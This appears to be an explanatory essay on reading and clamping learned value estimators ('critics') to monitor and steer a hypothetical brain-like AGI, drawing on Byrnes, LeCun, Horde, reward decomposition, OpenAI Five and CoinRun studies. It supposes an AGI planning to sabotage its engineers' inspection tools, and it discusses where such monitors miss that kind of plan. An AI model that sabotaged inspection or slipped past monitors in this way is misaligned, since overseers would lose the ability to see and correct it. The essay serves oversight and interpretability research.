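# Reading and clamping learned value estimators to monitor and steer a brain-like AGI

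## Learned critics in the brain and in a brain-like AGI

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a critic is a learned module that estimates what a state, a thought or a plan will lead to. Game-playing programs typically have a single critic, which outputs one number estimating how well the game will go. Animal brains may contain hundreds of critics, each predicting a particular outcome such as pain, a meal or a racing heart. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could do all the kinds of intellectual work people do, might also have many critics if its designers modeled it on the brain. They could also add critics of their own, such as one that predicts whether a plan breaks a norm.

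If part of a brain-like AGI predicts that a plan will lead to pain, people might read that prediction to learn what the AGI expects and what its goals are. They might also change which plans it carries out by holding the prediction at a fixed value or changing how much weight it gets. Nobody has built an AGI of this kind. The evidence comes from animals and far simpler artificial agents, so any conclusion about a brain-like AGI is an inference.

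Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses the term "brain-like AGI" for an AGI that learns and thinks on principles similar to the human brain's. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his notes on revising a long series of posts, identifies those principles with a not-yet-invented form of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns to predict the world, learns from rewards what is worth pursuing, and uses its predictions to search for plans. Byrnes expects the brain's methods to reach AGI because they are already enough for everything people do, but he thinks today's language models could not found a company and build it up over years without human help. Many AI researchers disagree. According to an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk, they argue that a large enough language model may store so much knowledge that it doesn't need to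 keep learning, and that it may predict well enough without a separate model of the world. If they are right, the essay concedes, Byrnes's account of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part acquires its content during life. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), he assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume to the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. This subsystem's adjustable parameters, which most neuroscientists take to be the strengths of connections between neurons, start at random values, so its first outputs are useless to the animal. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, forms the Steering Subsystem. Evolution has fixed most of its circuits, which implement rules such as "when cold, get goosebumps". It has its own sensory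 processing and supplies the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem. In a comparison Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a human cortex and a squirrel cortex may run much the same learning algorithm, but the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

Within the Learning Subsystem, the cortex builds a world model, a vast set of unlabeled concepts that the animal uses to predict and imagine. The planner, which Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, uses the world model to produce one thought after another, each of which may be a plan, a memory or a passing idea.

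The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to any of this. A genome can connect a brainstem detector for expanding dark shapes to a mouse's running-away circuit because both are in predictable places. It cannot do the same for the concept of debt, because which neurons store that concept depends on what each brain learns. Yet people lose sleep over debt, and in a similar example from the Asterisk essay, someone feels ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, though nothing in the hypothalamus represents scientists or admiration. Some component has to translate learned concepts into terms that fixed circuitry can use. In Byrnes's account, the critics do this, and he calls them Thought Assessors. Each takes in activity from the planner and the world model and predicts one particular signal in the Steering Subsystem.

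This is also why critics look promising for seeing inside such a system. The engineers of a brain-like AGI would have no list of what each unit in its world model stood for, but they would know which signal each critic had learned to predict, because they built it. This advantage is limited to what the signals measure. Engineers can give a robot a damage sensor and train a critic on its readings, but no sensor detects broken norms, so a critic for norm-breaking would need another source of ground truth, perhaps people who label actual breaches.

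Not all researchers accept that the cortex starts without content. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as roughly on his side, but says that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and others who believe in innate mental modules would reject the premise. If the second group is right about brains, evolution could have wired some concepts straight to fixed reactions, and animals would depend less on critics to translate between the two. The dispute matters less for an AGI whose world model starts from random values, because it would need that translation however human infants begin.

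### How a critic learns

The simplest critic looks only a fraction of a second ahead. Byrnes introduces it in *The short-term predictor* (revised January 2026) with a golfer who hears someone yell "Fore!" and, half a second later, takes a ball in the face. After enough repetitions the golfer flinches at the shout. The circuit responsible needs three connections to the rest of the brain:

- The context lines carry any information that might help, relevant or not.
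- The output is the prediction, which here doubles as the command to flinch.
- The supervisor carries the ground-truth signal, here the blow itself, which arrives afterwards and shows what the output should have been.

In Byrnes's toy version, the circuit tracks which context lines tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor, then connects those lines to the output. Real neurons could do something similar through synapses that strengthen or weaken depending on the relative timing of activity in three cells, which carry the context, supervisor and output signals.

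Learning of this kind is fast because the supervisory signal shows whether the output was too high or too low. A reward alone indicates only whether things went well or badly, so the learner has to find out by trial and error what to change. The predictor can also use any concept in the world model as context. A hardwired reflex might respond to a rapidly growing blob in the visual field, but only a learned predictor could respond to knowing that one is on a golf course.

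What a predictor's output means depends on how strongly the predictor learns from each kind of error. If the circuit corrects itself strongly after missing a blow and weakly after a false alarm, it will end up firing at even the slightest risk. If the proportions are reversed, it will fire only when a blow is nearly certain. Two predictors with the same supervisor can therefore give different outputs in the same situation without either being faulty, so someone reading a pain critic in an AGI would have to know how its learning rule weighted the two errors.

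A flinch requires predicting only half a second ahead, but judging a plan may require predicting results an hour away. Byrnes gets this longer horizon from a feedback loop, in which the predictor sends its output to the Steering Subsystem and can receive that output back as its own training signal. Fixed circuitry in the loop switches between two modes. In "override mode", it has independent evidence, such as pain or the taste of food, and sends that back as ground truth. In "defer-to-predictor mode", it has no such evidence and sends back the predictor's latest output as if it were ground truth.

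His example is a person who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. Putting it on triggers an override, a positive signal grounded in warmth and touch. No such signal arrives during the thirty seconds on the stairs, so the loop runs on the predictor's own positive output, which keeps the person climbing.

As long as the context stays the same, a predictor in such a loop can confirm any output, because output and supervisor agree, the error is zero and nothing changes. The predictor gets its ground truth from the overrides. An output that already matches the next override produces no error either during the wait or when the override arrives, so learning settles there. If the context changes in the meantime, the newer output serves as the correction for the older one, so an estimate made with more information improves one made with less. Byrnes worked out this circuit by reasoning, without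 simulating it, and he presents it as a teaching model, with real brains likely to blend the two modes.

The psychiatrist David Burns's account of losing his fear of heights is an example of the loop in its static state. As a schoolboy, he stood at the top of a tall ladder, at his drama teacher's suggestion, until the fear went away. It did not lessen for more than ten minutes, then disappeared within moments and never returned. Byrnes's interpretation is that the fear critics had the same context throughout and so kept producing the same output, until a brainstem circuit overrode them and the resulting error changed their connections. One anecdote cannot establish that such a circuit exists, but it illustrates the prediction that a critic learns little from exposure until some ground truth contradicts its output.

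### The temporal-difference error

The correction of an earlier estimate by a later one is the core of temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method for training critics in artificial agents. After each step the learner computes an error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent has just left and $s'$ is the state it has reached. $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the critic's estimates of future rewards from those states, and $r$ is the reward the agent collected on the way. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The error $\delta$ is positive when the step turned out better than the critic estimated and negative when worse. The critic then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error it applies.

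An agent moves from a corridor that the critic values at 4 into a room it values at 10, and receives no reward on the way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the corridor's value rises from 4 to 4.5. If the room's value stays the same, repeated visits move the corridor's value towards 9, where the error is zero. Because there is no reward, the critic learns entirely from its own estimate of the room's value, and a mistake in that estimate would carry over to the corridor's value.

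Neuroscientists take TD learning seriously as a description of brains because, as the Asterisk essay recounts, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel errors in predicting reward. One objection is that textbook TD learning carries information about a reward back only one step per attempt. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a brain would need about ten million holidays to learn to predict a holiday from plans made a month earlier. Byrnes answers that a brain's context includes ideas that last. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a critic that links it to food once can predict food from the bus the next time. How far ahead a critic can predict therefore depends on the concepts available to it, and the same would presumably hold in an AGI.

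Byrnes's loop also differs from the textbook in what the critic estimates. A textbook critic estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards, while his estimates the next override, whenever it comes. The target for $V(s)$ is the override signal if there is one and $V(s')$ otherwise. Suppose a plan will bring a reward of 2 and, one step later, a reward of 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the textbook value at the start is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, and the value in Byrnes's version is 2. The difference disappears for a program like AlphaGo, which gets one reward at the end of each game of Go. For a machine with many rewards, it would matter a good deal to anyone reading the output, since the same high number could mean a single large reward soon or a long run of small ones. Byrnes calls neither version exact, but he thinks brains are much closer to his, partly because people do not remember a stubbed toe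 that hurt for forty seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for twenty.

### Valence and the place of the amygdala

In Byrnes's account, one critic plays a special role in decisions by predicting valence, the overall positive or negative value the system gives to the current thought. The planner produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym", and all the critics score it at once. The Steering Subsystem then sets the actual valence by combining their scores with its own information about pain, hunger and the like. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought persists and begins to direct the muscles. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the planner produces another.

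The critic's guess can differ from the actual valence. Byrnes's favourite example is an experiment with very salty water. The valence critic has learned from past experience to predict something bad, but the animal is now short of salt, and a separate critic predicts the taste of salt. In Byrnes's interpretation, the Steering Subsystem overrides the valence guess and the animal seeks out the salt. If a system built this way behaved similarly, someone reading only its main value estimate would predict the wrong behaviour.

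In this scheme, the amygdala contains only some of the brain's critics. Byrnes now places most critics in what he calls the extended striatum, which includes the caudate, nucleus accumbens, lateral septum, part of the amygdala and some neighbouring tissue. He assigns most of this region to valence and a few similar critics, in loops that run through the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in selecting actions. The smaller share includes parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. There he expects dozens to hundreds of side-by-side critics for bodily reactions such as freezing, cortisol release or immune activation. Holding one of the amygdala's outputs fixed would therefore be quite different from fixing the overall value of a plan. Byrnes has revised the anatomy substantially since 2022 and admits that his evidence for this part is not very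 solid.

Neuroscientists disagree about what the amygdala encodes. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* recounts that early work treated it as a centre for fear and for rapid responses to threat. Later studies also implicated it in happiness, humour and reward learning, and brain imaging that averages over the whole structure finds a signal for how intense an emotion is, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The evidence from single cells is more mixed. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* reports neurons that track subjective value in several of the amygdala's subdivisions, and the review *Targeting Histamine and Histamine Receptors for Memory Regulation* finds support for both valence cells and salience cells, which respond to how much a stimulus matters, whether it is good or bad.

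Each of these possibilities would require interpreting the signal differently. A value signal falls as a plan gets worse. A salience signal rises for both a feast and a predator, and a signal that triggers freezing may carry no information about food. Byrnes's theory can accommodate all of them, because different clusters of cells could have different supervisors. This flexibility also makes the theory hard to refute with a few recordings. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to him, calls the theory far from validated in its details.

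### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

The division between a fixed source of motivation and a learned forecast of it does not depend on Byrnes's neuroscience. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, arrived at a similar design through engineering and described it in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the design's six modules. Among them, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

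The sixth module computes cost, a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hardwired, cannot be altered by training, and registers immediate trouble such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in constraint on behaviour. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. In slides for a colloquium in April 2022, LeCun (2022) drew several fixed costs beside several trainable ones and labelled the trainable group "Equivalent to a critic in RL". LeCun's agent minimises discomfort whereas Byrnes's seeks positive valence, but in both designs fixed circuitry defines what is good or bad, and learned critics forecast it for the planner.

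LeCun and Byrnes disagree about the amygdala. LeCun's paper compares it to the fixed intrinsic cost and connects fear and elation with the trainable critic, in passages that Byrnes quotes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In Byrnes's scheme, the amygdala learns. This matters in practice because the meaning of a learned critic may change after someone first checks it, while the meaning of a fixed component would not.

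*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on LeCun's proposal, lists pain, pleasure and hunger under the intrinsic cost and attributes the influence of culture, norms and other people to changes in the critic. The trainable critic would then be the part that predicts whether a plan breaks a norm, so training could instil that prediction and later training could remove it. Byrnes grants that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable and even kind machines, but only if someone solves a hard, unsolved technical problem about the intrinsic cost. Even a critic that forecasts the intrinsic cost perfectly doesn't help if the intrinsic cost measures the wrong thing.

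LeCun's proposal left much of the critic unspecified. Meta AI's statement listed among the open questions precisely how to train the critic and how the memory should store past states and their costs. Four years later, *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) found that the design still had no rules for what the memory keeps, how it indexes events in time or when it discards them, even though the critic has to learn from remembered states and the costs that followed them.

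The world model has come further. LeCun has left Meta for a start-up, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), which raised $1.03 billion to pursue the approach (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, 2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the work begins with fundamental research. The approach is based on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of world model that predicts a compressed representation of what comes next instead of every pixel. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises working systems built on this idea, including one that learned from internet video and then controlled a robot arm on tasks it had not trained for. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a small model, with 15 million parameters, that learns directly from pixels and handles two- and three-dimensional control tasks.

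Many of these systems plan without a trained critic, by searching for actions whose predicted outcome is close to a goal in the model's internal representation. This distance can mislead, because a state may be close to the goal in the representation but separated from it by a wall. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) therefore shapes the representation so that the distance between a state and a goal equals the negative of a learned value, roughly the effort still needed to get there. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) comes closer to LeCun's design. Its critic learns by temporal differences from recorded data and estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal from the state in which a plan would end. A second network, the planner, takes the current plan, the critic's estimate and its gradient (how the estimate would change with small changes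 to the plan), and returns a better plan. The planner gets information about the task only through the critic. In both systems the learned value concerns the distance to a given goal state, which is much narrower than pain, hunger or the breach of a norm.

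## Reading what a critic predicts

A critic that outputs only an overall value gives people little insight into an agent's motives. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, a 2021 post he described as brainstorming, Byrnes imagines that engineers have worked out that their AGI is thinking about its own thinking. The thought may be part of a plan to sabotage their inspection tools or a harmless way to reason more efficiently, but they would learn from the critic only that it has high value. They also couldn't tell whether the AGI wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else, since both raise the same number.

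*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a racing game. The value the agent gave to swerving does not show whether it swerved to head for the goal or to avoid a crash.

Byrnes's remedy relies on a reward usually being the sum of different things. A person gets some reward from eating when hungry and some from learning that an admired acquaintance likes them, and Byrnes thinks the brain adds these up. An AGI might get rewards for satisfying its curiosity, following instructions and keeping to norms. Engineers would normally add these up and pass the total to the learner, but Byrnes proposes that they pass on each amount separately.

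### One critic for each kind of reward

The method has four steps:

1. The engineers split the reward into components that mean something to them. At each moment the total reward is the sum of the components, $r = \sum_c r_c$.
2. They train one critic per component. Each critic applies the temporal-difference rule to its own component and computes its own error, $\delta_c = r_c + \gamma V_c(s') - V_c(s)$.
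3. When the system compares plans, it adds up the critics' outputs, $V = \sum_c V_c$, and prefers the plan with the highest total.
4. The system also adds up the errors and trains the planner on their sum, just as it would with a single critic.

The errors of the separate critics add up to the error of a single critic trained on the total reward. Suppose the corridor with a value of 4 leads to a room with a value of 10, where someone has left a private diary open. The room's value consists of 12 for curiosity and −2 for norms, and the corridor's value comes entirely from curiosity. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the curiosity critic's error is 0.9 × 12 − 4 = 6.8 and the norms critic's error is 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8. These add up to 5, the single critic's error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the corridor's values become 4.68 for curiosity and −0.18 for norms, which add up to 4.5, the single critic's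 updated value.

Since the totals are the same, the agent walks down the corridor as readily as before. But people can now see that the corridor's appeal comes from curiosity and that the agent expects it to lead to a small breach of norms, even though standing in a corridor breaks no norm. Each component propagates back from the reward separately, over any number of steps. Byrnes describes a mental trick that an AGI values because it once helped with brainstorming, which helped with proving theorems, which helped with debugging code, and so on through ten more links to some basic drive. People could see which drive gave the trick its value without understanding the trick.

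Byrnes claims that the split makes no difference to what the system does. This is true when the critics store a separate number for each state and learn at the same rate. In a neural network whose critics share layers, training several outputs changes those layers differently than training one does, so the split could slightly change the agent's behaviour. Byrnes expects the split to improve the network's accuracy, because separating unrelated rewards gives the network some information about how the total arises.

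The separate critics' predictions also add up to a single critic's prediction only under the textbook rule. In the loop that Byrnes later proposed for the brain, a curiosity critic could receive an override while a norms critic kept forecasting, but a single critic could not do both at once.

Byrnes estimates that the extra critics would add a few per cent to the computing required, because giving a large network 20 value outputs instead of one increases its connections by only a small fraction. Splitting up the planner's training as well would take several times as much computing, because it would require nearly a separate planner for each component, so he has the planner learn from the total. A few months after writing the post, he added that he now believed the human brain does more or less what he had proposed.

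Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), who study agents with several objectives, take a similar view of animals in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They point out that even an animal's salt intake depends on several signals, from taste receptors, the gut and detectors of the blood's concentration. They were replying to four researchers who had argued that maximising a single reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence. Vamplew and his co-authors object that an agent which observes only the total reward has no basis for learning about its parts. For the same reason, engineers who wanted to read separate critics would have to supply separate signals from the start of training.

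### Comparing two plans

Suppose a brain-like AGI is considering two plans, and its three critics score them as follows.

| | Curiosity | Instruction-following | Norms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 | 1 | −3 | 6 |
| Plan B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| A minus B | +6 | −2 | −3 | +1 |

The AGI chooses plan A. People who saw only the totals would learn just that it slightly prefers A. If they also saw the separate scores, they would learn that A scores higher only on curiosity, that it does less to follow instructions, and that the AGI expects it to break a norm. They could then stop the plan before it starts, or change how much each critic counts, as the next section describes.

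The bottom row of the table is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. Three differences are easy to read, but an AGI might have hundreds of critics. They also defined a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It adds up the disadvantages of the chosen plan, here 2 + 3 = 5, then takes the plan's advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds that total. Curiosity, at 6, is enough by itself. Finally, it selects the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every selected advantage is necessary, meaning that these disadvantages add up to more than the selected advantages would without the smallest one. Without curiosity no advantages remain, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the largest, norms.

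The short explanation is therefore that curiosity outweighs norms. It leaves out instruction-following, so someone who read only this version would not know that plan A also does less of what people asked for. An explanation this short suits a programmer who wants the main reason for a choice better than an overseer who wants to know every drawback.

Even the full table leaves out a lot. The −3 for norms could mean a certain breach valued at −3, a one-in-ten chance of a breach valued at −30, or, because of discounting, a serious breach far in the future. It doesn't show which norm the plan would break, who would suffer, or what the plan is. The 0 for plan B might mean that the critic predicts no breach, or that its training included nothing like the breach plan B involves.

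The table would help with Byrnes's sabotage example only if the norms critic had learned in training that tampering with inspection tools counts as a breach. An AGI might value both sabotage and harmless self-improvement mainly out of curiosity, and without that training the norms critic would not distinguish them.

### A fixed list of questions

Byrnes calls this way of understanding a system "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation of the real thing. Real interpretability, in his sense, would let people look at any part of a learned system and understand what it is doing, how and why. Reading critics answers only questions that the designers chose beforehand, such as whether a thought involves eating or something the system has learned to associate with eating. He considers this far short of real interpretability but better than nothing.

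The designers can add questions to the list, including ones about things the agent isn't rewarded for. For example, they might want to know how much electricity a plan will use even if the agent gains nothing by saving it. They could then train a monitoring-only critic on readings from an electricity meter, using the same temporal-difference rule. People read this critic's output, but the system leaves that output out of the total that ranks plans and leaves the critic's error out of the sum that trains the planner. If the critic shares layers with the rest of a neural network, the designers must also stop its errors from changing those layers. Otherwise, learning to predict electricity use would gradually change how the agent represents the world, and perhaps what it does.

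Byrnes wrote that he had found no tests of such a system in a very quick search. Readers of his post pointed him to several, the oldest from a decade earlier.

### Horde and the questions a robot can answer

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, proposed that a robot could store its knowledge of the world as a large collection of critics. They called them demons and trained them all in parallel on the same stream of experience. Each demon estimates whatever its designer wants to know, whether or not that involves reward. The designer specifies four things: a way of behaving, a quantity $r$ to add up at each step, a condition for stopping, and a final quantity $z$ to add at the end. The critic then estimates the average of

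$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T)$$

where $S_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $T$ is the step at which the condition for stopping is met. To predict how many more moves a game will last, the designer sets $r$ to 1 and $z$ to 0 and stops at the end of the game.

This gives each critic's output an exact meaning that people can check. If a critic predicts that a game will last 30 more moves, anyone can count the moves.

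The researchers tested the idea on the Critterbot, a small three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. One critic learned to predict how long the robot had before it reached a wall, measured in time steps of about 30 milliseconds until a front infrared sensor passed a threshold. During training, the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting. The predictions closely matched the actual times at three different ranges of the sensor. Another critic predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. Its prediction adjusted when the researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, and again when they moved it to a wooden floor.

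The wall critic predicted when the robot would reach the wall if it kept driving forward. It did not predict that the robot would do so, and the robot often reversed. Someone monitoring an AGI would need to know whether a critic had learned to predict that a plan would cause harm if carried out or that the agent is about to cause harm, because the two predictions call for different responses.

Each of these two experiments used a single critic, but the group also ran Horde in real time with thousands of critics on laptop computers. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) reports that a robot had accurately learned thousands of such predictions in real time, though only about one way of behaving at a time. Computing power therefore doesn't tightly limit how many predictions a simple robot could learn.

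In another experiment, eight critics each learned how to maximise a different sensor's reading while the robot spun more or less at random for 100,000 time steps. The researchers occasionally paused the learning to test one of the critics by letting it choose the robot's movements. By the end, all eight did nearly as well as possible, even though they had no influence over the robot while learning. A critic is therefore monitoring-only because of how engineers connect it to the agent, and the same critic could control the agent if they connected it differently.

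### When critics assume different futures

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that separate critics can give a false picture of an agent whose rewards the designers have split perfectly well. They worked with Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking a particular action in a particular state. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), had used separate critics to speed up learning. In HRA, each critic moves its estimate towards

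$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s', a')$$

where $a'$ ranges over the actions available in the next state. Each critic thus assumes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that critic's own component. But the agent can do only one thing at a time, and it chooses by the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore used a rule in which the system first finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total, and every critic then moves towards

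$$r_c + \gamma Q_c(s', a^+)$$

They proved that with this rule, which they call decomposed reward Q-learning, each critic's estimates converge to its reward component's true value under the best overall behaviour. The proof covers only agents that keep a table of values and try every action in every state infinitely many times, so it gives no guarantee for neural networks.

They compared the two rules in CliffWorld, a grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15. The grid was small enough for them to calculate the correct values exactly. Averaged over five runs, the critics trained by the new rule ended up with almost no error, and the agent found the best route. The HRA agent stopped in the square directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so HRA's gold critic scored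 pushing against the wall higher, as if the agent would go back for the gold later. Its treasure critic scored waiting no lower than taking the treasure, as if the agent would take it later. The total therefore included both later rewards, although the agent would never collect either.

A norms critic trained this way would predict the fewest breaches the agent could commit if avoiding them were its only goal. It might therefore predict few breaches even when curiosity was about to lead the agent to break a norm.

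Good performance does not rule out this fault. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that an HRA agent can choose well while its separate values fail to describe what it will do. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that an HRA agent in a simulated highway learned about as well as an agent with an undivided reward, but that result does not show that its separate values were accurate. To test a set of critics, engineers would have to compare each critic's predictions with what happened.

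Their other test was Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. They split the reward into eight components: a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, penalties for the fuel used by the main and side engines, and four "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning by rewarding things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The agent trained by the new rule landed safely, but its critics showed that the shaping rewards determined almost all of its decisions, even near the ground, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most. From its behaviour alone, they would have concluded that it was trying to avoid a crash. Byrnes hopes for discoveries of this kind, which reveal that an agent is doing the right thing for reasons its designers had not intended.

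The separate values also exposed a bug that would have gone unnoticed in a total mixing penalties and bonuses. Some HRA critics predicted large positive values for components that could only be penalties, such as the one for high speed. The researchers traced the error to Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's parameters. Adam had produced small positive values early in training, and later estimates built on and amplified these.

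These case studies were meant for experts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an experiment that tested bar charts of separate values and maps of an agent's attention on 124 people without such expertise. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), explanations based on rewards may help laypeople see how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but people need further explanation before they can act on them. An overseer who sees −3 for norms likewise knows that something may be wrong but not what to do about it.

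### OpenAI Five's forecasts of its own game

The program OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it played the reigning world champions, OG. Its designers wanted to know whether it was planning to attack a tower, for example, or merely doing as much damage as possible in the next few seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the small networks they added to predict, from the program's memory, whether the team would win, how each hero would rank in wealth at the end, and whether a given hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building.

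The program trained on 30-second segments, most of which ended long before anyone had won. For the last segment of a game, the training target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For every other segment, the designers used the network's own prediction at the end of the segment as the target, so they trained these predictions much as one trains a critic.

Only the building forecasts were used purely for monitoring. The designers used them to study the main program's play and blocked their errors from changing it. They also blocked the wealth forecast's errors, but a scripted routine used that forecast to decide which hero should buy items for the whole team. The win forecast very slightly influenced the main program's training, for what the designers call historical reasons, and they also used it to choose heroes before a match. Forecasts added for inspection are evidently convenient for other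 purposes, and engineers who want to reserve a critic for monitoring would have to prevent such uses.

In the first game against OG, the forecast chance of winning fell at about five minutes, when the human players killed several of the program's heroes. It reached 95 per cent at about 18 minutes, when the program's team killed three human heroes in a row. The building forecasts for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero as human players chased them away. Minor computer-controlled units destroyed the tower half a minute later, but the forecasts had been right, since they covered only whether those two heroes would help destroy it.

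To interpret the forecasts correctly, a reader needs to know how the designers trained them. The building forecasts discounted later events over a horizon of two minutes. An output of 0.5 could therefore mean either an even chance that the hero would help destroy the building immediately or certainty that it would do so in a little over 80 seconds. The win forecast reflected the program's own skill as well as the state of the game. It gave a low value to Earthshaker, a hero that human players rate more highly, because the program had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities.

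*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) tested similar forecasts on 1,000 games that the program played against itself. Accuracy on the team's own targets peaked after about 10,000 versions of the program, while accuracy on the opponents' targets kept improving until training ended at 56,000 versions. In the first game against OG, the forecasts pointed to the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. Some forecasts were wrong. In one scene, the network predicted that a hero would die, but the hero narrowly escaped.

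Raiman and colleagues take these results as evidence that OpenAI Five planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead, but they did not check how well a network could make the same forecasts from the visible state of the game. A good human spectator can often see an attack coming from the heroes' positions. The program's memory contained information about those positions, so the forecasts may have relied on the same kind of inference, without reading any plan. The difference may not matter to an overseer who wants to know what will happen next, but it does matter to someone looking for a plan that has not yet affected anything visible, such as the sabotage in Byrnes's example.

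### Tracing a value back to what the agent saw

All these methods add predictions to an agent. Researchers can also trace a single existing value to what produced it in the agent's surroundings. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) does this for an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs to the right, avoids enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end of the level. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the critic's output is roughly the chance that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for time.

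They looked at the third of the network's five image-processing layers and calculated how much the activity at each point in the image raised or lowered the value. They then reduced that activity to a few recurring patterns and named each after the objects that triggered it, such as coins or buzzsaws. Displaying these patterns let a viewer see a coin raise the value or an enemy lower it.

The researchers searched for steps where an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had estimated. They found two mistakes, each of which lasted a single step and had no effect on what the agent did. In one, the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network misidentified a yellow-brown curve in the background as a coin. In the other, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network misidentified the agent's own grey-blue body as a buzzsaw. Someone who saw only the values would have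 noticed the changes but not that the network had misidentified something in the image.

An explanation like this could still be a plausible story that the researchers read into the picture. To test theirs, they edited the network by hand to make the agent blind to the pattern they had labelled as buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while failures for other reasons hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures due to those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. The labels were therefore largely right but incomplete. When the researchers left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of them, so the edited agent must have had another way of detecting buzzsaws that the display had missed.

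The method worked only for agents with varied experience. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two people judged how many of the patterns made sense. They found that about 4 to 53 per cent did for agents trained on 100 levels, and 70 to 96 per cent for agents trained on 100,000. An agent that had seen only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasted, and its value estimate depended on irrelevant background objects. The researchers call the judgements subjective and the link between variety and readability highly unproven.

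A brain-like AGI would have extremely varied experience, which on this hypothesis should make its concepts easier to recognise. But people already have words for everything in CoinRun that affects the value. An AGI's critics might respond to concepts that nobody has named, or to a feature that only correlates with the one that matters.

### Learned values in current systems

Researchers have kept developing separate critics since these experiments. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 10 works that explain an agent's choices by the rewards it expects, mostly by splitting the reward into parts, and 16 that explain them by the states it expects to reach. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists reward decomposition as one method that could help engineers understand agents in communication networks.

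*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) splits predictions by time instead. For each action, its method forecasts the outcome at each future step up to a fixed limit. The method can train the ten-step forecast on the nine-step forecast made one step later. It also covers actions the agent would not choose, so people can compare the expected outcomes of different actions. For plan A, such a forecast could show whether the −3 for norms was expected at the start or near the end. If it was expected near the end, people might still have time to intervene.

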